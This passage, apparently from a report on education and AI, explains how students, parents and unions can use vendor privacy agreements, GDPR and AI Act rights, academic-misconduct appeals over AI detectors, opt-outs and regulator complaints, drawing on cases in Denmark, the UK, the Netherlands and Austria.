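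The larger problem is that deleting the prompts doesn't remove what the model has learned from them. The Standard doesn't require a company to retrain or withdraw a model, and a company can't easily remove one student's story from a trained model. The district could ask a court to order the model's withdrawal, but the judge would have to weigh one student's story against the harm to everyone else who uses the model. Ending the contract would protect her future work but do little to protect the story the model has already learned from.

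If the district had never opted in, it could rely only on its existing contract. The Academy would also be in a weak position, because the ten principles bind the company only for products it supplies to customers who have opted in.

### The Anthropic agreement

In November 2026, Anthropic signed a version of the Standard covering Claude for Teachers, which gives teachers in American schools free access to the company's AI model. It took effect on 10 November, according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026). The AFT (2026) announced that the signing made the protections enforceable in thousands of schools. *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the AFT's statement that the Standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers.

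If that is right, these districts have an advantage over Microsoft's, because nobody has to know about the Standard and ask for it. But Anthropic's agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction opens with the same wording as Microsoft's. Under that wording, a company makes the terms available on request and owes the principles to customers who have opted in. As of 20 November, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for schools from kindergarten to grade 12, did not mention the Standard, and it has a clause that makes the terms and the policies they refer to the parties' whole agreement. Anthropic could settle the matter by writing to each district. Until it does, a district should ask for written confirmation that the Standard is part of its contract.

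Anthropic's ordinary terms already contain a training ban that its customers can enforce, so much of the protection doesn't depend on the answer. The terms are stricter than the Standard on some points but very weak on damages.

| | The Standard, as Microsoft signed it | Anthropic's school terms |
|---|---|---|
| May the company train on customers' data? | No, except for safety and security | No |
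| Notice of a data breach | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Deletion | Within 180 days of the district starting it | Within a reasonable time on request; within 30 days of the contract ending, with exceptions |
| Checking compliance | Certificates and some records | The customer may audit at its own expense, normally once a year |
| Disputes | As in the district's contract | Arbitration in San Francisco, unless the law of a public school's state forbids it |
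| Damages | As in the district's contract | At most $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more |

Anthropic offers Claude for Teachers to qualifying districts at no cost, according to *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*. A district that has paid nothing could recover at most $100 for a breach of contract, unless the Standard or state law overrides the cap. It could still ask for an injunction.

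Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) bars the company from making material changes to the terms in the middle of an order without the school district's agreement, unless a change in the law requires them. Renewing, however, counts as accepting any new terms, so someone in the district has to read them every time.

A teacher who signs up by herself is Anthropic's customer, so she can enforce the training ban in her own name. If her school has its own written agreement, that agreement governs instead, and Anthropic moves accounts on the district's domain into an account that the district manages. The teacher then loses her contract claim and depends on the district. But signing up alone also carries a legal risk. Sparks reports that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload student work without further approval from their district might break federal privacy law.

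### Objections and replies

Removing names from data doesn't always make it anonymous. Sparks imagines a teacher who uploads a reading plan for students with a type of dyslexia. A student's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine shows signs of the same condition. Another teacher asks an AI tool to help her write to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Together the three texts could identify the child and reveal the disability and the divorce. Sparks notes that no research has tested this with student data, though studies of other data show that AI models can often re-identify people.

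The Standard deals with most of this example. Essays and lesson plans are not telemetry, and Microsoft can't train on them, even with names removed. The remaining risk is that Microsoft decides what counts as telemetry, and a district can't easily see what it includes. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City affiliate, claimed only that the standards start to address student privacy.

Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Josh Golin, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach*, argues that schools are in no position to carry out and enforce such a contract, and that this should be a regulator's job. He wants industry-wide laws that state attorneys general and private citizens can enforce. He also thinks the agreement avoids the main question of whether students should be using these products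 at all.

Weingarten responds that nobody else had acted. In the AFT's announcement, she called anything short of legally enforceable terms "simply a wish list", and she has said the union will keep campaigning for laws. The agreement doesn't commit the unions to AI in every classroom. The AFT wants to keep student-facing AI out of elementary schools, and Mulgrew supports New York City's moratorium.

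Golin is right about enforcement. A district that depends on Microsoft for its email and documents will hesitate to sue the company over one student's prompts, and it may have no lawyer who has read the Standard. His criticism supports adding a law, but it doesn't show that students would be better off without the contract in the meantime, unless, as he fears, lawmakers treat the contract as a reason to do nothing.

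The Academy's funding is a more awkward problem, because Microsoft and Anthropic, the companies it is supposed to police, are partners in the $23 million arrangement that pays for it. Microsoft has agreed to defend the Academy and the AFT, and to pay the damages, if a district or user sues them over one of its products. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center mocks Weingarten for praising Anthropic's work on privacy while the company encouraged teachers to upload student rosters, diagnostic data and attendance records.

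The unions reply that educators lead the Academy and that safety rules were always part of its purpose. Weingarten describes the Microsoft terms as "hard-fought", and they contain promises that a company wouldn't volunteer, such as a study whose findings Microsoft can't edit. The AFT can also, on its own, expel a company, and it gets most of its income from members' dues. Still, neither the Academy nor the AFT appears to have taken enforcement action against a company yet, so it's unclear whether the Academy would expel one of its own funders over a serious breach.

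### Model clauses from the state

A state can spare its districts much of this negotiation by writing the clauses itself. Since 2015, California has required school technology contracts to include certain terms, including the district's control over student records and a ban on using those records for anything outside the contract. A contract that lacks these terms becomes void if the party at fault doesn't correct it after notice, so vendors have a reason to include them even when a district forgets to ask.

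Many American districts also use a model privacy agreement from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of schools, state agencies and vendors. A vendor that signs it with one district can offer the same terms to others in the state, which then only have to countersign. In the European Union, public buyers can use voluntary model clauses written for AI. The March 2025 revision has a full set for high-risk systems, which includes a right to audit, and a lighter set for other systems.

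Weingarten told K-12 Dive's Modan that she hopes the Standard's safeguards will one day be "embedded in law". A state that wrote them into law could strengthen them by extending the training ban to general-purpose products when schools use them, turning the list of forbidden uses into duties for districts, and letting students and parents enforce the terms.

Without such a law, affected people have to get the district to use its rights. A school board that votes on contracts can refuse any that leave out the Standard. A union could ask for a clause that requires the district to add the Standard wherever a company offers it, and to send the company a notice of breach within ten working days of a credible report. The union could fairly argue that the district must negotiate over this clause, because the Standard protects teachers' data too. If the district agreed to the clause and then ignored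 the ninth-grader's story, her teacher could file a grievance, but the student would still need a teacher willing to do so.

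## Challenging a decision about oneself and opting out

Some laws and university rules entitle a student to an explanation, a human review or a hearing when an AI system has assessed her. She can use these rights on her own, which union contracts and vendor agreements rarely allow. Sometimes she or her parents can also refuse a tool before it assesses her.

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

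The Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly enough to include a score. It is harder to determine whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. A school can't escape Article 22 by having someone click "approve", because guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and actually considers it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had removed drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their role was much more than symbolic.

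The effect on the person must also be serious. The guidelines give university admission as an example. A final exam mark that decides whether a student gets a university place would very probably qualify, and a weekly spelling quiz wouldn't. A test that puts a child in the lower maths group for a year is a less clear case.

Even a decision that meets all these conditions can be lawful. The GDPR allows it if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A state school will find it hard to rely on consent, since a pupil can't freely refuse the school that grades her. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must set its own safeguards. The reviewer may still give her the same mark, but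 the school can't normally charge her for the review, the way the International Baccalaureate Organization charged for its appeals in 2020.

The UK has since loosened its own version of these rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions as long as people can get a human review, and keeps the stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### When a score counts as the decision

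A bank turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it gave only a general outline and said the bank had made the decision. If that were right, she would have had nobody to question, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had reported that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects a person even if she hasn't objected.

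The essay scorer would raise a similar question in a European school. A student could ask how many of the 140 marks the teacher changed. If she changed only two, she "draws strongly" on the software, but that argument is much weaker if she changed forty.

The comparison is imperfect because the ruling concerned contracts, which pupils at state schools usually don't have. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, whereas a school's vendor normally works on the school's instructions, so the student would have to take action against the school. But the Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection, and the same gap could arise in a school.

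### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers decisions that a deployer, such as a school, makes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The school must provide this explanation and can't just refer her to the vendor.

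Article 86 doesn't entitle a student to a new decision. A school that honestly explains a bad mark complies with the article. To seek a new mark, the student has to use that explanation in an appeal.

It is also unclear whether she can use the right yet. The amendments of July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, points out. They postponed chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading students have had the right since August. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a school could reply that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

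| Situation | Human review under GDPR Article 22 | Explanation under AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks a final exam and nobody checks | Yes, unless a law authorises it with other safeguards | Yes, once the right applies |
| Software marks the exam and an examiner nearly always agrees | Arguable since SCHUFA | Yes, once the right applies |
| A detector flags a take-home essay and a lecturer gives it zero without looking further | Arguable since SCHUFA | Doubtful |
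| A detector flags the essay, and a panel reads the drafts and hears the student | Probably not | Doubtful |

The last two rows are uncertain because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes detecting prohibited behaviour "during tests", and an essay that a student writes at home over three weeks may not count as a test.

### An automated exam grade

If an exam board in the EU uses software to mark essays and a student misses a university place by one point, she should first ask whether a person considered her mark. If nobody did, and no law authorises automated marking, she has a strong claim to have a person mark her essay. If an examiner did, she can ask what the examiner saw and how often examiners depart from the software's marks.

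A candidate who disputes her mark gains little by asking the exam board to correct her personal data. In *Nowak* (2017) the Court of Justice held that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data, but that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change her answers afterwards. The right could help if the board had mixed up two scripts. Similarly, the US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets students ask for a hearing to correct a mark that the school recorded wrongly, but not to argue that an essay deserved a better one.

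### An accusation based on an AI detector

An AI detector estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, added one in 2023. In a plagiarism case, the university can put the copied source next to the essay, but a detector produces only a percentage and some highlighted text, so a fair case has to depend on other evidence.

The correct result also isn't always clear. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that text lightly edited by AI can be seen as AI writing or as a person's own work with some help. A student who polished her grammar with software might break the rules at one university but not at another.

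The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales under the Higher Education Act 2004 (Committee of University Chairs, *Complaints relating to academic misconduct*, 2023). Under the OIA's *Casework note* on AI, the university must prove misconduct on the balance of probability. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) includes six case summaries that show how such cases go wrong. The OIA upheld two of the complaints in full and one in part, settled one and rejected two. It chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often students win.

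The student first needs to get the evidence. The OIA expects universities to tell her in writing what she may have done wrong and why they think so, and to give her everything relevant, including the detector's report. By contrast, the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells students that they cannot see the percentage or the highlighted text.

She should then collect notes, drafts and earlier versions. One postgraduate's essay contained references that didn't exist, which the university treated as a strong sign of AI. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't shown why it found the explanation and evidence unconvincing, and the university offered to decide the case again.

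At the hearing, universities often hold a *viva*, an oral exam on the submitted work. An international student failed one after Turnitin had flagged their coursework. The student pointed out that they had written the coursework long before the viva and had used the writing assistant Grammarly, which they thought the rules allowed. The university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and had never asked how they had worked on the assignment. The OIA upheld the complaint.

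Another panel claimed that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The full transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google. The OIA also criticised the university for not considering whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers of English, though it accepted a separate finding that someone had given the student too much help. Students therefore have good reason to ask for a transcript or recording, although it won't help everyone. One student told the examiners in a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation. They hadn't declared this use of AI, and the OIA rejected their complaint.

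An internal appeal usually comes next, often on limited grounds such as a procedural error or new evidence. In one case, an autistic student got a mark of zero after a panel compared their essay with other work that it hadn't fully shared with the student. They appealed, explaining that the university had cleared them when the same detector flagged an earlier essay. The university rejected the appeal, but the OIA found that the panel hadn't properly considered the student's plans and notes or given adequate reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

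### What an outside body can do

A student in England or Wales normally has to finish the university's own procedures before complaining to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Of the complaints the OIA closed in 2025, it rejected 20% as ineligible, mostly because students had complained too early. It took 81 days on average to handle a case, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and found 61% of complaints about academic discipline unjustified.

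The OIA reviews whether the university's process was fair, not whether the student cheated. If it finds the process unfair, it recommends that the university decide the case again, and the university can reach the same result. The OIA can't make a university comply, but almost all do. Of the 676 recommendations it made in 2025, 58 went unmet, all of them made to one college that said it had no money to pay its students. The OIA published the college's name and informed the regulators.

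The OIA also won't rule on academic judgement. An MBA student ran their dissertation feedback through a detector and complained that a machine had written part of it. The university answered that AI detectors weren't conclusive or reliable, and the OIA agreed that the marker's own account deserved more weight than the detector's result. A student whose own university relies on a detector may want to quote that university's answer.

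Australia's National Student Ombudsman has taken complaints since February 2025. The Australian Department of Education's *National Student Ombudsman now taking complaints* lists disciplinary processes and unreasonable delays by the university among the matters students can complain about. The ombudsman has stronger investigative powers than many complaints bodies. The Lawyer Mag's *National Student Ombudsman launched to address university complaints* reports that it can demand documents, enter premises and require staff to answer questions.

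Like the OIA, the National Student Ombudsman recommends steps to the university at the end of an investigation. According to The Sector's *National Student Ombudsman now available to support ECEC students and others*, it considers whether a decision was unreasonable, unjust, oppressive, discriminatory or otherwise wrong, and can pass information to regulators. It can't change a grade, but an official from its office said in ADCET's *Introduction to the National Student Ombudsman* that it might examine the process behind one. By that reasoning, it could examine how a university used an AI detector, even if it couldn't judge the quality of the essay.

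Students elsewhere may have to go to court. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* (2026) describes a New York case in which Adelphi University had to clear an autistic student's record.

### When many appeals add up

Each of these students' complaints concerned one essay. In two of the cases, the OIA also asked the university to review its procedures, which could help later students get the evidence in time, but it told neither university to stop using its detector. The OIA made 107 such good-practice recommendations in 2025 across all kinds of complaint.

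Complaints would probably have more effect if someone counted them. The University of East Anglia told someone who requested figures that it doesn't routinely record which misconduct cases involve AI (*FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*). Such a university could clear fifty students in a year without noticing that the same tool had flagged them all. A campus ombudsperson can sometimes see patterns across cases. At the University of Victoria in Canada, one drew on individual cases to report that rules on AI were often broad and vague, according to The Martlet's *Report suggests students being treated unfairly in academic misconduct cases*.

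*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents from Australian Catholic University (ACU) showed nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called those figures "substantially overstated" but gave no total of its own. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that AI featured in about half of the confirmed breaches. If the documents and the university's fraction are both right, about 1,500 referrals were dismissed, though not all of them concerned AI.

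Some of those students suffered serious consequences before the university cleared them. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, had "results withheld" on her transcript for six months and believes this contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. A paramedic student faced a report that attributed 84% of his essay to AI. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for their internet search histories, which shifted the burden of proof onto the students.

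ACU said it had immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone, but emails and documents that Bergin describes indicate that the university regularly relied on only the Turnitin report. ACU had advised staff, in *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, to use the indicator with caution and submit supporting evidence.

The university dropped the detector in March 2025 because it found the tool ineffective, having known of problems for more than a year. The failed accusations probably contributed, but there is no evidence that appeals alone caused the decision. Students who had already lost months got no remedy from it.

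Other universities have left Turnitin for mixed reasons. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that the University of Westminster cited the risk of false positives and the confusion of having several submission systems. Newcastle was worried about the use of student and staff data for AI. Neither university gave student appeals as a reason.

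A challenge to one decision can help other people if someone checks whether the same fault affected them. In 2025, teachers in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed odd scores on state test essays that software had graded. The state raised the matter with its testing contractor, which rescored about 1,400 essays, whereas an ordinary appeal by one child would have corrected only that child's score.

### Refusing a tool beforehand

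In the United States, parents' best-known right of refusal comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which applies only to children under 13. It requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information online. But under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, a school can consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The company then deals with the school, which can ask it to delete the data or stop collecting more. A parent who objects to the essay scorer has to persuade the school to make that request.

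The FTC revised its rules in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply. It had proposed adding the school's power to consent to the rules but left it out, so that power still rests on guidance. The FTC also said a company needs separate parental consent before it gives children's data to another company to train AI. A school probably can't give that consent, because the training serves a commercial purpose.

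This Act offers teenagers nothing, and the federal law on student records doesn't normally require a parent's consent before a school shares data with its vendors. Another federal law lets parents keep children out of certain surveys about sensitive subjects such as mental health, religion or family income. That law might cover a wellbeing chatbot that asks such questions, but it wouldn't cover an essay scorer.

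Recent state rules help only some families:

- Ohio passed a law in 2025 that required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. A district can satisfy it without letting parents refuse a tool.
- Nevada barred public schools in 2025 from using AI to do counsellors' and psychologists' mental health work. This protects all pupils, including those whose parents never read the notices.
- California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026. From January 2027, businesses that let software alone decide on matters such as admission, diplomas or expulsion must offer an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules could cover a large commercial college but not a public school.

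Parents also need to know what their child will do instead. The federal children's privacy law doesn't require a school to provide an alternative, and a company may end the child's access. An older Minnesota law is more useful because, if parents object to the content of teaching materials, the school must make reasonable arrangements for alternative instruction and can't penalise the child for using them. But parents may have to pay for any teaching they arrange themselves, and a district could argue that scoring software isn't "content".

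Under the GDPR, a European school that relies on consent to use a pupil's data must let the family refuse without penalty, so it needs to offer a real alternative. If the school relies on its public task instead, a pupil or parent can object under Article 21, and the school must then stop using the data for that purpose unless it shows compelling reasons to continue.

The obvious alternative to the essay scorer is a teacher's mark. A teacher can manage that if one family opts out, but if 100 of her 140 students do, she will need more time to mark, and the district will have to decide whether the tool is still worth paying for.

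## Complaints to regulators

A complaint to a regulator can start with one child's case and end in an order that covers a whole system, whereas an opt-out protects one child and an appeal usually changes one mark. In 2019 a Danish father complained about his son's school laptop, and in January 2024 Denmark's data protection authority ordered 53 local councils to change how their schools used Google's products.

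### Filing a complaint under the GDPR

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to a data protection authority if they think someone is using their personal data unlawfully. Complaining is free, and they can file where they live, where they work or where the breach happened. In Europe, a student could complain about how the essay scorer uses her essays and marks. Her teacher could complain about any logs the scorer keeps on the teacher's own marking, but not about the student's data.

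Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a teacher or student can ask a non-profit organisation to file the complaint for them. The organisation must have public-interest aims and be active in protecting people's data rights. A privacy group clearly qualifies. A teachers' union is less certain to qualify, but the Court of Justice accepted a consumer association in 2022, and a union that regularly deals with workplace surveillance could make a similar argument. Article 80(2) lets each country allow such organisations to complain without anyone's mandate. In countries that don't allow this, a union needs at least one teacher willing to put her name to the complaint.

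A data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate. If it doesn't deal with the complaint, or doesn't inform the complainant of its progress or outcome within three months, she can take the authority to court under Article 78 of the GDPR. She can also challenge a decision to reject her complaint. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that judges must review such a decision in full, because a complaint is more than a petition. But it held in September 2024 that an authority needn't impose a fine or any other measure if none is necessary, for instance because the organisation has already fixed the problem.

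The remedies vary a great deal in how much they change:

| Power under Article 58 | What it does | Example from schools |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells an organisation that a planned use would probably break the law | 51 Danish councils, 2026 |
| Reprimand | Records a breach but leaves the system running | Chelmer Valley High School, UK, 2024 |
| Order to answer a request | Gets one person her data | Microsoft, Austria, 2025 |
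| Order to comply | Makes the organisation change the system by a deadline | 53 Danish councils, 2024 |
| Ban | Stops the use of data, temporarily or for good | Helsingør, Denmark, 2022 |
| Fine | Makes the organisation pay | Kópavogur, Iceland |

A complaint about only one wrong mark is likely to lead to a narrow remedy. The student would do better to explain how the scorer treats everyone's essays and ask the authority for an order to comply. An authority can also widen an investigation on its own initiative, or start one without a complaint. Iceland's authority examined the use of Google Workspace in the country's five largest municipalities as part of a joint European inquiry. EDPB's *Icelandic SA*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, reports that the Icelandic authority fined one of them, Kópavogur, €19,907 and ordered it to comply. The fine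 is small for a municipality, so the order probably mattered more. Each country decides whether authorities can fine public bodies.

### The Danish Chromebook case

The Danish case began when a friend of an eight-year-old boy in Helsingør borrowed his school computer and posted a YouTube comment that showed the boy's name and school, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024). The boy's father, Jesper Graugaard, had never set up a YouTube account for him.

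The computer was a Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS operating system. About half of Denmark's municipalities used Chromebooks in teaching, and most handed them out with the standard settings, as DK Nyt's *Brug af Chromebooks overtræder GDPR* reports. In February 2020, Aalborg, Tårnby and Ballerup blocked YouTube during school hours without waiting for an order.

After looking into that comment, the authority investigated what Google did with pupils' data. It first ruled against Helsingør in September 2021. On 14 July 2022 it banned the council from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Google Workspace for Education, Google's package of school software. According to the EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace*, the ban would last until the council had documented and assessed its use of data and made it comply with the GDPR.

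As the new school year began, Helsingør council decided at an emergency meeting to withhold Chromebooks from about 8,000 pupils who used them every day. The decision was initially for a week, and teachers could keep using theirs (DK Nyt, *Byråd i Helsingør stopper midlertidigt brug af Chromebook*). The authority upheld its ban on 18 August but suspended it on 8 September, after the council had identified uses that were unlawful or whose risks it hadn't properly assessed.

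The authority replaced the ban with orders that the council correct its contract with Google, map where pupils' data went, update its impact assessment and set a timetable for fixing whatever remained unlawful. By 24 October, it had sent the same orders to 52 other councils. The councils sent a joint answer with 32 annexes the following June.

The order of 30 January 2024, Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), distinguishes between two groups of purposes. The councils could lawfully share pupils' data with Google to deliver the services and keep them secure. They had no legal basis for sharing it so that Google could improve its products, measure the performance of ChromeOS and its Chrome browser, or develop new features for them. The authority suggested three solutions:

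- The councils could stop sharing the data, which would probably require Google to build a way to cut it off.
- Google could stop using the data for those purposes.
- Parliament could pass a law that clearly allowed the sharing.

The councils had until 1 March to explain their plans and until 1 August to comply. Ignoring the order could have meant a fine or up to six months in prison. In June 2024 Google agreed not to use the disputed data, according to KL, the association that represented the councils (DK Nyt, *KL*). The authority then found that the councils had complied with the order (DK Nyt, *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning*, 2024).

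The change affected what Google could do with pupils' data in all 53 municipalities. Pupils kept the same laptops and software, so they would hardly have noticed. Acting together probably helped the municipalities, as KL had complained earlier, in DK Nyt's *Helsingør skal i dialog med Google om Chromebooks*, that each council had to take on a technology giant alone.

The last decision came on 29 January 2026 and concerned companies outside the EU that process data for Google. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, reports that the authority expressed serious criticism of 51 councils and warned them about the settings and safeguards they still needed. The authority added that the councils could have avoided this by making the assessments before buying the products. By then the eight-year-old was about fourteen. His father, Graugaard, had told parliament that he was still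 finding faults in the system himself in January 2023, and he thought it unreasonable that he had to act as the council's data protection officer.

### Findings without a binding order

Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, with about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, had used fingerprints for canteen payments since 2016. In March 2023 it switched to facial recognition and sent parents a slip to return if they didn't want their child to take part. *Reprimand* (2024), from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, found this unlawful because consent requires a positive action, so an unreturned slip didn't count, and because most pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. The school also had not done the required impact assessment or consulted parents or pupils.

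The case began without a complaint from any of them, when the school's own data protection officer sent the ICO an impact assessment for review in January 2024 and ICO staff noticed that it was late. Internal emails that the ICO later released show that the review team didn't usually investigate or issue reprimands. The team gave the school until 5 June to comment on a draft, but the school didn't reply.

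The ICO's *Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments* (2024) announced the reprimand on 23 July. The regulator recommended that the school consider bias and whether its cashless system was necessary and proportionate. These recommendations weren't binding, but failing to fix the breaches might count against the school in a future case. The main improvement for pupils came in November 2023, when the school began asking each of them for explicit consent, two months before the regulator heard about the system.

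Chelmer Valley High School could have learned from an earlier case in North Ayrshire. Concerns about facial recognition in nine schools there arose in 2021, and the regulator later told the council that it had probably broken the law (ITV News, *Chelmer Valley High School used facial recognition tech on pupils illegally*, 2024). Pupils who complain in the UK also have a weaker right against the regulator than those in the EU. A UK tribunal can order the regulator to deal with a complaint or report on its progress, but can't reconsider the outcome.

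Robin Pocornie, a master's student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, repeatedly got the messages "face not found" or "room too dark" from the proctoring program Proctorio during online exams in 2020–21, and she sat with a lamp shining in her face. She suspected that the program couldn't recognise her because she is black. In July 2022 she filed a discrimination complaint with a national equality body, according to NL Times' *Webcam exam software “discriminatory,” doesn’t recognize darker skin tones, says student* (2022).

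Proving that software discriminates usually requires data that only the university or the vendor has. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights therefore shifted the burden of proof in its interim ruling, described in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie couldn't test the software, so the Institute let her rely on general research showing that face detection works less well on darker skin. Together with the problems that both sides agreed she had experienced, this was enough to presume discrimination. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to disprove it. The university had cited a study commissioned by the vendor, but outsiders couldn't read it, and the university's own figures didn't properly compare her with other students.

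The university then produced better evidence, and in October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software hadn't discriminated against her. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) reports that the Institute found she hadn't had more problems than other students, and that hers had other causes, such as a poor connection or her glasses. The Institute didn't rule out that Proctorio might discriminate in other situations. It did find discrimination in how the university had handled her complaint, which had waited seven months, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023).

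The ruling wasn't binding, though well over three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to some measure. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider remote exams. Pocornie didn't get an order against Proctorio, but she made the university produce data it would probably not have given a student who simply asked. The case also shows how hard it is to prove bias from one person's experience. A group complaint, with login records from many students of different skin colours, would have tested the software much better.

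### When the school and the vendor blame each other

Nearly every complaint about school software raises Bovens's problem of many hands, the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when several parties contributed to an outcome. The GDPR assigns responsibility by role. The *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and the *processor* handles it on the controller's instructions. Two organisations that make the controller's decisions together are joint controllers, and a person can use her data rights against either.

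The clearest example is an Austrian complaint about Microsoft 365 Education. A father asked what data the product held about his daughter, a pupil. The school, the education ministry and Microsoft referred him to one another, and none of them could explain what data the product collected, according to CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students*. noyb (2026), a privacy group in Vienna, says it filed two complaints in June 2024. In October 2025 Austria's data protection authority held the school, the ministry and Microsoft jointly responsible. It also found that Microsoft had violated the pupil's right of access and ordered the company to give her the data.

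The second complaint concerned tracking cookies, small files that record what a user does in a browser. According to Microsoft's documentation, they were used for advertising, among other purposes. The school and the ministry hadn't known about the cookies, and CyberInsider's *Microsoft ordered to halt illegal tracking of children in Austria* reports that neither could have switched them off. On 21 January 2026 the authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using unnecessary cookies on the pupil's devices.

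Microsoft had argued that its Irish subsidiary was in charge of the product in Europe. The Irish authority normally leads cases against companies whose main European base is in Ireland, and noyb accuses it of hardly enforcing EU law. The Austrian authority could rule on the case itself because it found that the American parent company made the relevant decisions.

More than a million students and teachers in Austria use the product, but noyb describes the decision as an order to stop tracking this pupil. The reasoning would also apply to the other users, since they use the same software. Microsoft told AFP it was reviewing the decision, and there appears to be no public confirmation that it has removed the cookies for everyone.

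In Denmark, the councils' mapping showed that Google was the controller for all personal data in ChromeOS and the Chrome browser. ChromeOS was covered by Google's general terms, which were an agreement with the individual user (a schoolchild and her parents) rather than with the council. The authority still addressed its orders to the councils, because they had chosen the products and made pupils use them. Datatilsynet (2024) stated that neither a vendor's market position nor the use of a standard product justifies breaking the rules. This put pressure on the councils, which then got the concession from Google.

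At Chelmer Valley, the reprimand went to the school alone because the vendor only processed the data for the school. The Institute likewise ruled on the Vrije Universiteit's conduct, not Proctorio's. But it didn't fault the university for failing to test the program for discrimination beforehand, because the university had relied on the vendor's information under the pressure of the pandemic. That is a generous excuse, and it should be harder to use when a university has several months to choose software.

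These results suggest that a student who complains about an essay scorer should name both the school and the vendor, and include any letters in which they refer her to each other. She doesn't have to work out who the controller is, because the authority can demand the contracts and technical records that would settle it.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act has a much broader rule on who may complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that polices AI products. A teachers' union could therefore complain in its own name about a tool that only students use. The article has applied since 2 August 2026.

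But the Act gives the complainant fewer rights than the GDPR does. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The Act doesn't set a three-month limit for informing her, and it has no equivalent of Article 78 of the GDPR, which lets a complainant go to court if the authority doesn't respond. National law may fill some of that gap. Where a tool uses personal data, it makes sense to file under both the Act and the GDPR.

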